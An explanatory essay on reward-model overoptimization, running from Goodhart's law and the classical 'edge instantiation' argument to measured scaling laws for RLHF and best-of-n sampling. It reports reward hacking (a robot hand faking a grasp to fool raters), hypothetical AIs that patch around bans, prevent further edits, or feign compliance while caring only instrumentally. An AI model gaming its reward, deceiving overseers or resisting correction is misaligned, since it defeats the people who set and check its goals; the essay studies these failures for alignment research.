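# From edge instantiation to measured reward-model overoptimization

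## Proxy goals, reward models and how hard a proxy is optimized

Reward-model overoptimization happens when developers push an AI system too hard toward an imperfect score. As the score rises, the real quality of the system's output rises at first, then levels off and falls. Researchers began to measure this systematically in language models in 2022. Early writers on AI risk had already argued that the highest-scoring solution to a stated goal tends to be an extreme one that the people who set the goal would reject, a claim known as edge instantiation.

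Both ideas depend on the gap between a true objective and a proxy. The true objective is what the designers want, whether or not anyone can measure it. The proxy is the measurable substitute that they optimize. For example, a teacher wants pupils to learn the material but cannot observe learning directly, and so marks homework. The marks track learning fairly well for most pupils, but a pupil who copies a classmate's answers gets the marks without the learning. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives this example alongside dozens of cases from machine learning. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down, which raised that face without stacking the block. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting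 a flaw in the reward instead of doing the intended task.

### Goodhart's law and its four forms

The general warning is called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in a 1975 article on monetary policy that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". Most people know it in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

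This law doesn't specify why the measure fails, how fast it fails, or whether it becomes merely less useful or actively harmful. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguished four mechanisms of failure.

Regressional Goodhart is loss that arises because selecting for a high proxy score also selects for noise in that score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone: tall people are better at basketball on average, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best one. The simplest model treats the proxy as the true value plus independent noise. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, worked out what follows if both parts have a normal (bell-curve) distribution:

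expected true value = average true value + (score − average score) × Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise))

Here Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If the true values and the noise have equal variance, an answer that scores two points above average is expected to be only one point better than average. This shortfall grows with the score, but the expected true value also keeps rising, so picking the highest scorer remains the right choice under this model.

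Extremal Goodhart is loss that arises because optimization reaches an unusual region where the proxy no longer tracks the truth. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speeds it was built for, so its readings are a good guide to wind damage in ordinary weather but not in a hurricane. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. It warns that extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate because behavior changes sharply as optimization scales up.

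Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises the proxy by means other than advancing the goal. For example, a teacher can raise grades by altering the records, without students learning any more.

Adversarial Goodhart occurs when a second party with its own goals exploits the proxy. In a story that may be legend, British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it.

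These mechanisms often occur together, but they have different effects. Well-behaved noise alone makes the gains smaller than the proxy score indicates. Gains turn into losses only when there is another problem, such as a proxy that becomes inaccurate in unfamiliar situations.

### How a reward model learns from comparisons

OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives "How helpful is this response?" as an example of a true objective for a language model. Judging helpfulness takes a person some care, and training requires far more judgments than people can supply. Developers therefore train a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers a judge would prefer, and use its output as the proxy. Training a language model this way is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

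*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example answers to prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, which gave six pairwise comparisons for four answers and 36 for nine. The researchers used these comparisons to train the reward model, a copy of the fine-tuned network altered to output a single number instead of text.

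Why ask for comparisons and not marks out of ten? People apply such scales inconsistently, and *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a recent textbook that still teaches this recipe, gives that as the reason. Training then consists of minimizing a loss for each pair:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

Here x is the prompt, y₁ the answer the person preferred, y₂ the answer the person rejected, and r the reward model's score. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts a difference in scores into the predicted probability that a judge prefers the first answer. That probability is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when the first answer leads by one point, and 88% when it leads by two. The loss is small when the reward model gives the preferred answer a clear lead, and large when it gets the order wrong. The formula uses only differences in scores, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary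 and researchers set it wherever is convenient.

The resulting reward model is a decent but imperfect predictor of human preferences. Ouyang and colleagues tested reward models on contractors whose judgments they had held out of training, and the models predicted the preferred answer 69.6% of the time. That is close to the 72.6% rate at which the contractors who supplied the training data agreed with one another. But the test used ordinary answers, much like those in the training data, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the models would judge the answers that hard optimization produces. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy".

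Human raters can also be wrong. Krakovna and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged whether a simulated robot hand had grasped an object. The hand learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to hold the object. A reward model that predicted their ratings perfectly would have rewarded this behavior.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes two common alternatives to human raters as a source of reward. Developers can have another AI model compare responses, but the reward then inherits that model's blind spots. They can also use automatic checks, such as unit tests for code or a checker for mathematical answers. These checks are harder to fool about the specific thing they test, but they are still proxies. If a check looks only at the final answer, a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound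 derivation.

### Two ways to optimize against the score

Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. The model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Then the cycle repeats on other prompts. Left unchecked, this can carry the model a long way from where it began, so developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier project that trained models to summarize Reddit posts, used this total reward:

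R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

The symbol π(y|x) stands for the probability that the model in training gives answer y to prompt x, and π₀(y|x) for the same probability under the starting model. The number β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The penalty discourages the model from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores can be trusted somewhat. Developers can also collect fresh comparisons on the new model's answers and train the reward model again.

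Best-of-n leaves the language model unchanged. It draws n answers to the same prompt, scores them all with the proxy, and keeps the highest scorer. With n = 1 this is the starting model, and a larger n selects more strongly for a high proxy score. The method is crude but can compete with reinforcement learning. OpenAI reported that best-of-64 beat the reinforcement-learning version of WebGPT, an experimental model that answered questions by browsing the web, perhaps in part because the model visited many more websites over 64 attempts. The drawback is the extra compute needed to generate n answers to every question.

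### KL divergence as a measure of optimization

To compare light optimization with heavy optimization, researchers need a number for how hard someone has pushed on the proxy, or in the usual phrase, how much optimization pressure they have applied. The common choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, between the optimized model and the starting model:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y|x) log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ), summed over all possible answers y

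In words: draw an answer from the optimized model, work out how many times likelier it is there than under the starting model, take the natural logarithm of that ratio, and average over many draws. If the two models behave identically the result is zero. The unit is the nat. (The drift penalty in the reward formula above, averaged in this way, is β times the KL divergence.)

Suppose one samples from the starting model until an answer falls in a chosen set, and each sample has probability p of doing so. The resulting distribution has a KL divergence of −log p from the starting model. Restricting a model to the best tenth of its answers therefore gives a KL divergence of 2.3 nats, and restricting it to the best hundredth gives 4.6.

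For best-of-n there is a standard formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Let an answer's rank u be the share of the starting model's answers that score below it. A random answer from the starting model is equally likely to have any rank between 0 and 1. The best of n random answers has rank u with density n·u^(n−1), because any of the n could be the best and the other n − 1 must all rank below it. Best-of-n therefore multiplies the probability of an answer of rank u by n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence from the starting model is the average, under best-of-n, of the logarithm of that factor, log n + (n − 1) log u. Since log u averages −1/n under best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

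For n = 16, log n is 2.77 and (n − 1)/n is 0.94, leaving about 1.8 nats. For n = 1,000, the terms are 6.91 and 1.00, leaving about 5.9 nats. Best-of-16 therefore moves a model about as far as restricting it to the best sixth of its answers, and best-of-1,000 about as far as restricting it to the best one in 370. Because the distance grows only logarithmically with n, reaching 10 nats requires an n of about 60,000. Developers who want to optimize much harder than that use reinforcement learning.

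Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula gives an upper bound on the KL divergence rather than its exact value, which much of the literature had overlooked. For example, if a model answers only "heads" or "tails", with equal probability, and the proxy favors heads, best-of-2 produces heads three times in four. The true divergence is 0.13 nats, but the formula gives 0.19. As n grows, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula's value keeps increasing. The error comes from drawing the same answer more than once. It is negligible when n² times the probability of the most likely answer is far below one, a condition that long free-form answers meet much more easily than yes-or-no answers.

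A second caution, from Gao and colleagues, is that KL divergence can measure the amount of optimization within one method but should not be used to compare it across methods. They found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n to get the same improvement. The comparison is difficult partly because a model can drift in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds nats without changing the score, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behavior a great deal and add very few nats.

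These tools make the old worry partly testable. Researchers can plot the proxy score and a trusted measure of quality against KL divergence and look for overoptimization, which begins where the true objective stops improving and starts to fall. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* included a curve of this kind in 2020, and systematic measurement followed in 2022. People who accept the same curves disagree about whether they confirm the older worry about extreme solutions, soften it, or change what it is about.

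## The classical argument that the best-scoring solution is an extreme one

The worry about extreme solutions predates reward models by many years. The people who developed it were considering what a machine far more capable than any that existed would do with a goal its designers had stated slightly wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set out the argument in *Edge instantiation*, a wiki page he last edited in 2016. In his account, designers have an outcome X in mind and give the system a scoring function F that sounds as if it should rate X highly. The system then looks for whatever maximizes F. On many kinds of problem, that maximum lies at an extreme edge of the possible solutions, where it may look to people like a bizarre case of X, or not like X at all.

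This is a special case of what Nick Bostrom called perverse instantiation in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading group's guide to part of the book, explains the term as an AI doing what you ask when the request is best satisfied in unforeseen and destructive ways. John Danaher retells Bostrom's example in a summary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Programmers tell an AI to make people smile, imagining that it will tell jokes, but it paralyzes people's facial muscles into a permanent grin because that is more efficient. The programmers then forbid it to interfere with facial muscles, so it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them.

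Perverse instantiation only requires a result that nobody anticipated, while edge instantiation adds the claim that this result is an extreme one. If a goal were merely ambiguous and a system picked at random among the solutions that technically satisfied it, the designers would sometimes get a strange result and sometimes an ordinary one. Yudkowsky argued that picking the highest-scoring solution instead favors strange ones.

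### Smiling faces

Yudkowsky's main example came out of a long dispute with Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) proposed building relatively simple machines that learn to recognize happiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more complex machines as their basic values, so that human happiness reinforced the complex machines' behavior and unhappiness discouraged it.

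Yudkowsky shortened this to a goal of making humans smile. The score is then the number of smiling faces. Matter is limited, so smaller faces allow a higher count. A system able to rearrange matter at the molecular scale would score highest by covering everything within reach with molecule-sized smiley faces. The goal doesn't mention size, but maximizing the count makes each face as small as possible.

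The short version of the dispute is a little unfair to Hibbard. He had warned against reducing a machine's values to a single number such as average happiness, since that might reinforce behavior that killed unhappy people, and he worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". But his plan, like RLHF, has a recognizer that learns from human examples and a more capable learner that trains against it, so the dispute is more relevant now than it was at the time.

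On a mailing list in 2003, Yudkowsky objected that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy such a reward, and that the system would appear to work as long as it lacked the physical ability to replace people with them. Hibbard (2003), in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, replied that any truly intelligent mind would build a model of the world in which happiness means family, food, freedom and friends, much as a baby's simple liking for warmth and milk grows into a rich attachment to its mother. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, objected more bluntly that Yudkowsky was assuming a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy yet unable to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face.

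Yudkowsky's essay *Magical Categories* gives two answers to Hibbard. The first is that a set of photos labeled as smiles, frowns, cats and boats fits a concept of "smile" that includes molecular smiley faces as well as it fits one that excludes them, because no such object appears in the photos. Which concept the system learns depends on how it generalizes. The second answer assumes that the system recognizes smiles perfectly. It would "appear to work correctly during its childhood", when it could produce smiles only by pleasing its programmers. Once it had the means, it would wire real human faces into permanent smiles and start copying them.

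Hibbard's objection partly answers the argument about learning, since better recognizers do make fewer mistakes of that kind, though whether they make few enough is an empirical question. It does not answer the second scenario, in which the recognizer is right about smiles but smiles are the wrong thing to count. It also confuses what a system can distinguish with what its reward counts. Bostrom replies to the same objection, in a passage Danaher quotes for the IEET, that an AI may well understand what its programmers meant but will care about it "only instrumentally", for instance in order to pretend to go along. Hibbard's 2001 design has this gap between understanding and reward from the start, because simple machines learn the values and more intelligent ones inherit them.

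### Variables left out of the goal

The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the general argument in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). When a system optimizes a function of n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, he wrote, it will often set the remaining variables to extreme values, and if people care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable. He compared this to the genie in the lamp and King Midas: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want." AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* places the remark in his wider argument, which assumes only that a machine is very good at making decisions, not that it is conscious or hostile.

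Yudkowsky applied Russell's point to two other goals. The universe with the most paperclips contains no humans, and a system that maximizes human safety drives human freedom to zero.

The qualifier "often" is needed because a system has no reason to change a variable that doesn't affect its objective. Freedom goes to zero in the safety example because nearly every freedom carries some risk, and humans disappear in the paperclip example because they use matter that could be made into paperclips. The claim therefore applies to variables that compete with the goal for something scarce, which may be most variables for a powerful system with an open-ended goal.

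### The flooded cauldron and the failure of patches

Much of Yudkowsky's page explains why it would not be enough for a designer to forbid the bad solutions they foresee. His example is the Sorcerer's Apprentice, in which an enchanted broom fetches water for a cauldron until it floods the place. The story became a favorite at MIRI. Soares (2017) used the same task in a talk at Google, *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*. He told Nautilus that he thinks it is a much better illustration than the Terminator films, because the broom does its job "all too well" rather than rebelling.

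In the most naive version, the score rises with the amount of water in the cauldron. 4,000 buckets score higher than four, so the system floods the workplace. The designer foresees this and orders the system not to move more than 50 kilograms of material in total. The system uses its 50 kilograms to build helper machines, the helpers build more helpers, and together they flood the workplace.

*Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on Arbital, a wiki to which Yudkowsky contributed, generalizes from cases like this. Plans that closely resemble a high-scoring plan usually score highly for the same reason, so if designers penalize that plan, the new maximum is likely to be a similar one that just escapes the penalty. In the article's example, an AI that maximizes human happiness at first tells jokes and takes out the garbage. When its programmers make it more capable, it plans to give people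 heroin. They penalize that, so it switches to cocaine, and when they penalize every listed drug, it starts researching a new one. After they penalize all forced drugging by the AI, it plans to have a separate machine do the drugging, then to pay humans to do it, and then to run an advertising campaign to get people to take heroin voluntarily. Each patch seems to work until the AI becomes more capable and finds new options. By the end it can prevent further edits, and it notices that it could alter human brains to produce their own opiates.

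Arbital gives three conditions for this pattern: the system searches for whatever achieves its goal, the setting is too rich for anyone to list every plan similar to a banned one, and the designers lack an exact definition of what they value. Tic-tac-toe fails the richness condition, since anyone can check every square. Chess is rich, but a chess program has an exact definition of winning, so nobody needs to keep patching its criteria for good play. People and firms already behave this way to some extent when they replace a newly outlawed profitable practice with a barely legal variant.

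The alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected in the comments on the Arbital article that nobody sensible would build a system that maximizes an explicit goal minus a list of bans, because the design looks "totally doomed" from the start. Yudkowsky answered that they might really disagree about whether advanced systems will "take the maximum of anything over a rich space". Later practice partly supports both views. Developers replaced hand-written goals with learned ones, as Christiano expected, but then trained models to maximize the learned score over the enormous space of possible answers.

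Another patch is to cap the score, so that the system stops once the result is good enough. Economists call an agent that settles for good enough a satisficer. Suppose the score is 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise. Flooding the room now earns nothing extra. But the system can't be certain that the cauldron is full or will stay full, so it maximizes the probability that it is. In Yudkowsky's numbers, filling the cauldron in the ordinary way might give a probability of 99.9%. Building copies of itself to refill the cauldron, in case one breaks down or somebody removes water, might give 99.99%, so the system builds the copies. Bostrom made the same point about a system whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. It can always raise its probability of success a little by counting them again.

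Some readers find these scenarios far-fetched, and *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* gives a less dramatic version. Let a factory's output be v, and let the AI's score be −(v − 15)², which is highest when output is exactly 15 widgets. Output varies at random, so the AI maximizes the expected score:

expected score = −var(v) − (average of v − 15)²

The second term vanishes if the AI runs the factory sensibly and averages 15, but the AI can always improve the first term by making output more predictable. For example, an ordinary factory with a standard deviation of 2 widgets scores −4. One that has built excess capacity and taken control of its suppliers might reduce the standard deviation to 0.1 and score −0.01. Even with a modest target, the AI pushes the variance to an unusually low value.

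The designer could go further and let the system accept any plan with at least a 99.9% chance of success. Carrying four buckets and flooding the room both pass this test, and the threshold gives no reason to prefer either. Yudkowsky argued that some other stage of the system's reasoning could then determine which plan it chooses. For example, one of the algorithms that generate plans might be minimizing its own use of disk space, and the flooding plan might take less space to store. The system might also delegate the job to a new agent that maximizes without restraint, since that would pass the test too.

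This last step is the weakest in the argument. The threshold only leaves the system with no reason to avoid the extreme plan, whereas the capped score gives it a definite reason to prefer that plan. An algorithm that saves disk space could just as easily settle on "carry four buckets, then stop". Bostrom's reply to the threshold idea has the same gap. He argues that nothing guarantees the AI would choose a humanly intuitive way of reaching 95% confidence, but this doesn't show that it would choose a catastrophic one. After summarizing these exchanges for the IEET, Danaher admitted "I don't know what to make of all this", because it is hard to say which outlandish possibilities deserve weight once a very advanced AI is involved.

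### Premises and ways out

Yudkowsky named two premises of this argument. The orthogonality thesis holds that high intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, so an extremely capable system can still pursue something its designers never intended. If the thesis were false, a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what people wanted and do it. The second premise, the complexity of value, is that no short formula captures what people care about. If one did, designers could write it down in full, and the highest-scoring outcome would be the one they wanted, even if it looked extreme.

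Another Yudkowsky essay, *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, shows how much an ordinary request leaves out. If someone wishes for their elderly mother to be out of a burning building, blowing up the building would get her out. The wish sounds safer than it is because people never consider plans they would hate.

The argument also assumes that the system searches hard for a maximum at some stage, which Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about.

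Yudkowsky proposed three ways to avoid this problem and allowed that there might be others nobody had thought of. The most direct, full coverage, is to build a system whose goal includes everything people care about, so that it has no omitted variables to push to extremes. This requires specifying everything people value, which the complexity of value makes hard.

Limited optimization means building a powerful system that reliably produces ordinary solutions at every stage of its reasoning. Such a system could still misread an ambiguous instruction, but it would not search out the worst reading. The satisficer was an attempt at this, and Yudkowsky considered the general problem open.

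The remaining approach is low impact, in which the system prefers plans that change little in the world beyond the task. In 2016 Yudkowsky knew of no formula that captured this. He also pointed out that some perverse solutions have no large effects, so a limit on impact would not rule them out.

### A formal model

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) formalized Russell's remark in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, and the person's utility increases with each of them. A resource constraint limits how large the attributes can all be at once. The person gives a robot a proxy that covers only J < L of the attributes, and the robot changes the world step by step to increase that proxy.

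Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four quantities can add up to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention. The best possible balance is 5 of each, for a total utility of 20. But well-being is very hard to measure, so the designer rewards only revenue and engagement. Utility rises at first, levels off and then falls. If diversity and well-being end up at zero, revenue and engagement reach about 7.1 each, for a total of only 14.1.

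The first theorem is that if the process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on a rewarded attribute. That would raise the proxy, so the process could not have settled. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that the result is unsurprising and that the endpoint "may not even be suboptimal".

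Their second theorem gives conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. Loosely, moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough to do serious harm before it reaches its floor. A typical case has diminishing returns, where each extra unit of an attribute adds less value or requires giving up more of the others. Under these conditions, optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually makes the person worse off than at the start, whatever algorithm the robot uses.

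In a toy example invented here for illustration, the true value is √x + √y, x + y = 10, and the reward counts only x.

| x (rewarded) | y (ignored) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 7 | 4.38 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 7 | 3 | 4.38 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

The proxy, x, increases down the table. The true value rises until x = 5 and then falls, and y is zero in the last row. The same setup therefore produces both an extreme endpoint and a smooth curve, so a smooth curve in an experiment is no evidence against edge instantiation. It isn't strong evidence of disaster either, because the true value at x = 9 is the same as at the start and falls below that only in the last step.

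The loss at the endpoint depends on how much the ignored variable matters when it is scarce. If y counts for a tenth as much, making the value √x + 0.1√y, it climbs from 1.30 to a peak of 3.18 and ends at 3.16. The solution is as extreme as before, but little value is lost. If the value is log x + log y instead, it starts at 2.20, peaks at 3.22 and then falls without limit as y approaches zero. In all three cases, an experimenter who stopped at x = 5 would see the true value rise and could not tell from that what the final value would be.

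Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examined two remedies. One, a form of low impact, requires the robot to hold every omitted attribute constant. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain, but a gain may be impossible. In the toy case, x can't rise above 1 while y is fixed at 9. Telling a robot to leave many attributes unchanged is also hard when nobody has listed them.

The other remedy is to keep changing the proxy. The person rewards whichever attributes matter most at the moment, watches what happens, and switches before the gains run out. In the toy case, this means rewarding x until it reaches 5 and then stopping. The guarantee requires that the robot reduce omitted attributes only when doing so increases rewarded ones, that it move slowly compared with the person's reactions, and that it not interfere when the person changes its goal. Without the first condition, the only plan that is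 safe in the worst case is to switch the robot off immediately.

The model simplifies real rewards by assuming that the proxy measures some attributes perfectly and omits the rest, whereas a reward model measures everything in an answer imprecisely, and some attributes better than others. It also doesn't specify how much optimization it takes to reach the peak.

### What the classical theory predicts

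The argument yields five predictions that experiments could in principle check:

1. If a system optimizes an incomplete proxy fully, the result is extreme, with the omitted variables at or near their limits.
2. The loss is severe. The final result is worse than the starting point, and for a very powerful system it is catastrophic.
3. Patches fail. When designers penalize one bad solution, the system moves to a similar one that the penalty doesn't cover.
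4. Weak systems show the problem mildly or not at all, because they can't find or carry out the extreme solutions.
5. Early fixes give false comfort. They work on weak systems, and developers conclude that they have solved a problem that returns when the system gains new options.

Yudkowsky aimed the last of these at people who prefer to build systems first and correct them as problems appear. Together with the prediction about weak systems, it makes the theory hard to refute, because a mild and easily fixed failure in a limited system is to be expected whether the theory is right or the problem is minor. The two accounts lead to different predictions only as systems become more capable and optimize harder. If the theory is right, the old fixes should then stop working and the losses should grow.

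## How overoptimization was measured from 2022 onward

The closest precedent for the larger experiments of 2022 is the curve that Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI plotted in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, using human judgments to measure quality.

### A curve with people as the judges

The task was to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens, or about 35 words. About 80 contractors compared pairs of summaries, and the researchers trained a reward model on their choices. In an earlier OpenAI project, labelers had often given high ratings to summaries that the researchers thought were only average, which lowered the quality of the trained models. This time, according to OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the company paid contractors by the hour, answered their questions in a shared chat room, and kept comparing their judgments with the researchers'.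 Labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%).

Moderate training against this reward model worked well. In 61% of comparisons, labelers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the ones Reddit users had written. The figure was 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries.

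The team then tested how far it could optimize against the reward model before the scores became useless. It used reinforcement learning to train several language models against an earlier version of the reward model, varying the strength of the KL penalty. Labelers compared each model's summaries with the human-written ones. With light optimization, the summaries improved. With more, people liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores became anti-correlated with human preference, so higher-scoring summaries tended to be worse.

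OpenAI reported that the best summaries had roughly the same predicted reward as the 99th percentile of the human-written ones. Quality therefore peaked about where the scores rose above the range that human summaries normally reach. Past that point, the reward model had few comparable human examples to keep its scores accurate, which fits extremal Goodhart. In 2022, OpenAI reported that quality under reinforcement learning usually peaked at around 10 nats, in summarization and the other settings it studied.

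The same study repeated the experiment with ROUGE, a standard automatic measure that counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. Using best-of-n with n up to 2,048, optimizing ROUGE made quality peak sooner, and at a much lower level, than optimizing a learned reward model did. So overoptimization isn't limited to neural-network rewards, and a better proxy can be optimized further before quality falls.

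Curves like these are expensive to measure with human judges. Estimating a preference rate with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 2,500 comparisons, so ten points on each of ten curves would take 250,000. That is nearly four times the 64,832 comparisons in the dataset that OpenAI released.

### A large reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues avoided this expense by letting a large reward model play the part of the people. They used the reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project, and treated its score as the truth. This is the gold reward. The experiment then went as follows:

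1. A language model, usually with 1.2 billion parameters and in a few runs with 6 billion, wrote pairs of answers to InstructGPT prompts, which cover a broad range of written instructions.
2. The gold reward model scored both answers, and the researchers marked the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They made 100,000 comparisons this way and held out 10,000 for testing.
3. They trained proxy reward models on these comparisons, with sizes from 3 million to 3 billion parameters.
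4. They optimized the language model against one proxy at a time, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and recorded the gold score as they went.

The gap between the gold model and a smaller proxy represents the gap between people and a real reward model. The proxies were trained only on which of two answers the gold model scored higher, not on the scores, just as a real reward model is trained only on people's choices. Gao and colleagues also trained two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters but left them out of the analysis because they performed barely better than chance.

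To make scores comparable, the researchers set the average score of the starting model's answers to zero in every case. They also rescaled the gold scores to have a standard deviation of one, so a gold score of 1 means one standard deviation better than the starting model's average answer.

For best-of-n, a statistical shortcut lets researchers estimate many points on the curve from one batch of answers. Suppose they draw four answers and want to estimate the gold score of best-of-2, which picks the answer with the higher proxy score from each pair. Four answers make six possible pairs. The answer with the highest proxy score is picked in three of them, the second-highest in two, and the third in one. If g₁, g₂ and g₃ are the gold scores of those answers, the estimate is (3g₁ + 2g₂ + g₃)/6. The same four answers also give estimates for best-of-3 and best-of-4, and the method works the same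 way for thousands of answers. If people provided the gold scores, they would have to rate every answer.

In both methods the proxy score kept going up, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell.

### Two formulas for the gold score

Gao and colleagues found that simple formulas fit these curves when they measured optimization by the square root of the KL divergence, d = √KL. The square root makes intuitive sense because, if scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one, shifting the whole curve up by m gives a KL divergence of m²/2 nats. The gain is therefore proportional to the square root of the divergence. A gain of one point corresponds to half a nat, two points to 2 nats, and three points to 4.5 nats.

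The formulas for the gold score R are:

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

Gao and colleagues fitted the constants a and b separately for each method and each proxy, so values of b cannot be compared directly between the two methods. In each formula, the a term is a steady gain and the b term is a loss that eventually outgrows it. They linked a mainly to noise in the proxy and b mainly to the proxy's failures on unfamiliar answers.

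The location of the peak follows from setting the slope to zero. For best-of-n:

a − 2b·d = 0, so d = a/(2b)

The gold score peaks at a²/(4b). It returns to zero, the starting model's score, at d = a/b, which is twice the distance at the peak and four times the KL divergence.

For reinforcement learning:

a − b·log d − b = 0, so d = exp(a/b − 1)

The gold score at its peak is b·d. It returns to zero when log d = a/b, where the distance d is e ≈ 2.72 times its value at the peak and the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value there.

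For example, if a = 1 and b = 0.2 in the best-of-n formula (invented values), the peak is at d = 2.5. That is a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, or an n of about 1,400.

| n | KL (nats) | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 1.25 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 1.25 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 1.22 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 |

Most of the gain comes from the first ten answers. The decline after the peak is shallow, and at n = 60,000 the model's score is only 7% below its best. Quality would fall back to that of the starting model at 25 nats, which takes roughly 200 billion answers to each question. With these values, best-of-n would waste a huge amount of computing long before it did serious harm.

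Reinforcement learning can reach a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n, and its peak is also more sensitive to b. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the peak comes at 7.4 nats. Reducing b by a tenth, to 0.45, moves the peak to 11.5 nats, and halving b moves it to about 400. In the best-of-n formula, halving b only quadruples the KL divergence at the peak. A small error in fitting b can therefore cause a large error in the predicted peak of a reinforcement-learning run.

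Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trying various shapes on their data and keeping those that worked best, rather than deriving them from a theory. The one for reinforcement learning can't be right near the starting point, because its slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) removes the problem, but when they tried it, the new formula predicted the gold score substantially less well at higher KL divergences. A power of d would also have worked, but it would have needed a third constant, and the best fits used such small powers that the result looked much like a logarithm.

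Gao and colleagues used their best-of-n formula to predict results they had not yet seen, which is better evidence than a fit to existing data, since anyone can find a formula that fits with enough attempts. They chose the formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new gold scores accurately. In the example above, someone who stopped at n = 1,000 would have seen a curve that had just become flat, so the later fall would have been a real prediction. The sixtyfold increase in n extends the test only modestly, however, because d rises only from 2.4 to 3.2. For reinforcement learning, the researchers fitted the formula to the early part of each curve and compared it with the rest, which is a weaker test because they had chosen the formula after seeing the whole curve.

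The proxy score was harder to model. It rose roughly in proportion to d, but a straight line didn't fit it well, and the formulas underestimated it at high KL divergence. The proxy curve doesn't bend where true quality begins to fall, so a developer who can see only the proxy score can't tell from it when that happens.

### Larger reward models and more comparisons

Gao and colleagues found that larger proxies did better when they varied only proxy size, keeping the language model at 1.2 billion parameters and the training data at 90,000 comparisons. In the best-of-n runs, both constants changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's size, so each tenfold increase brought a similar improvement. In the reinforcement-learning runs, a single value of a worked for all sizes, and b fell as the proxy grew, which by the formula above makes the peak later and higher. Because the trends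 are smooth, a developer could in principle measure a few small proxies and estimate the best gold score that a larger one would allow. The size of the language model, by contrast, hardly changed the KL divergence at which the gold score peaked.

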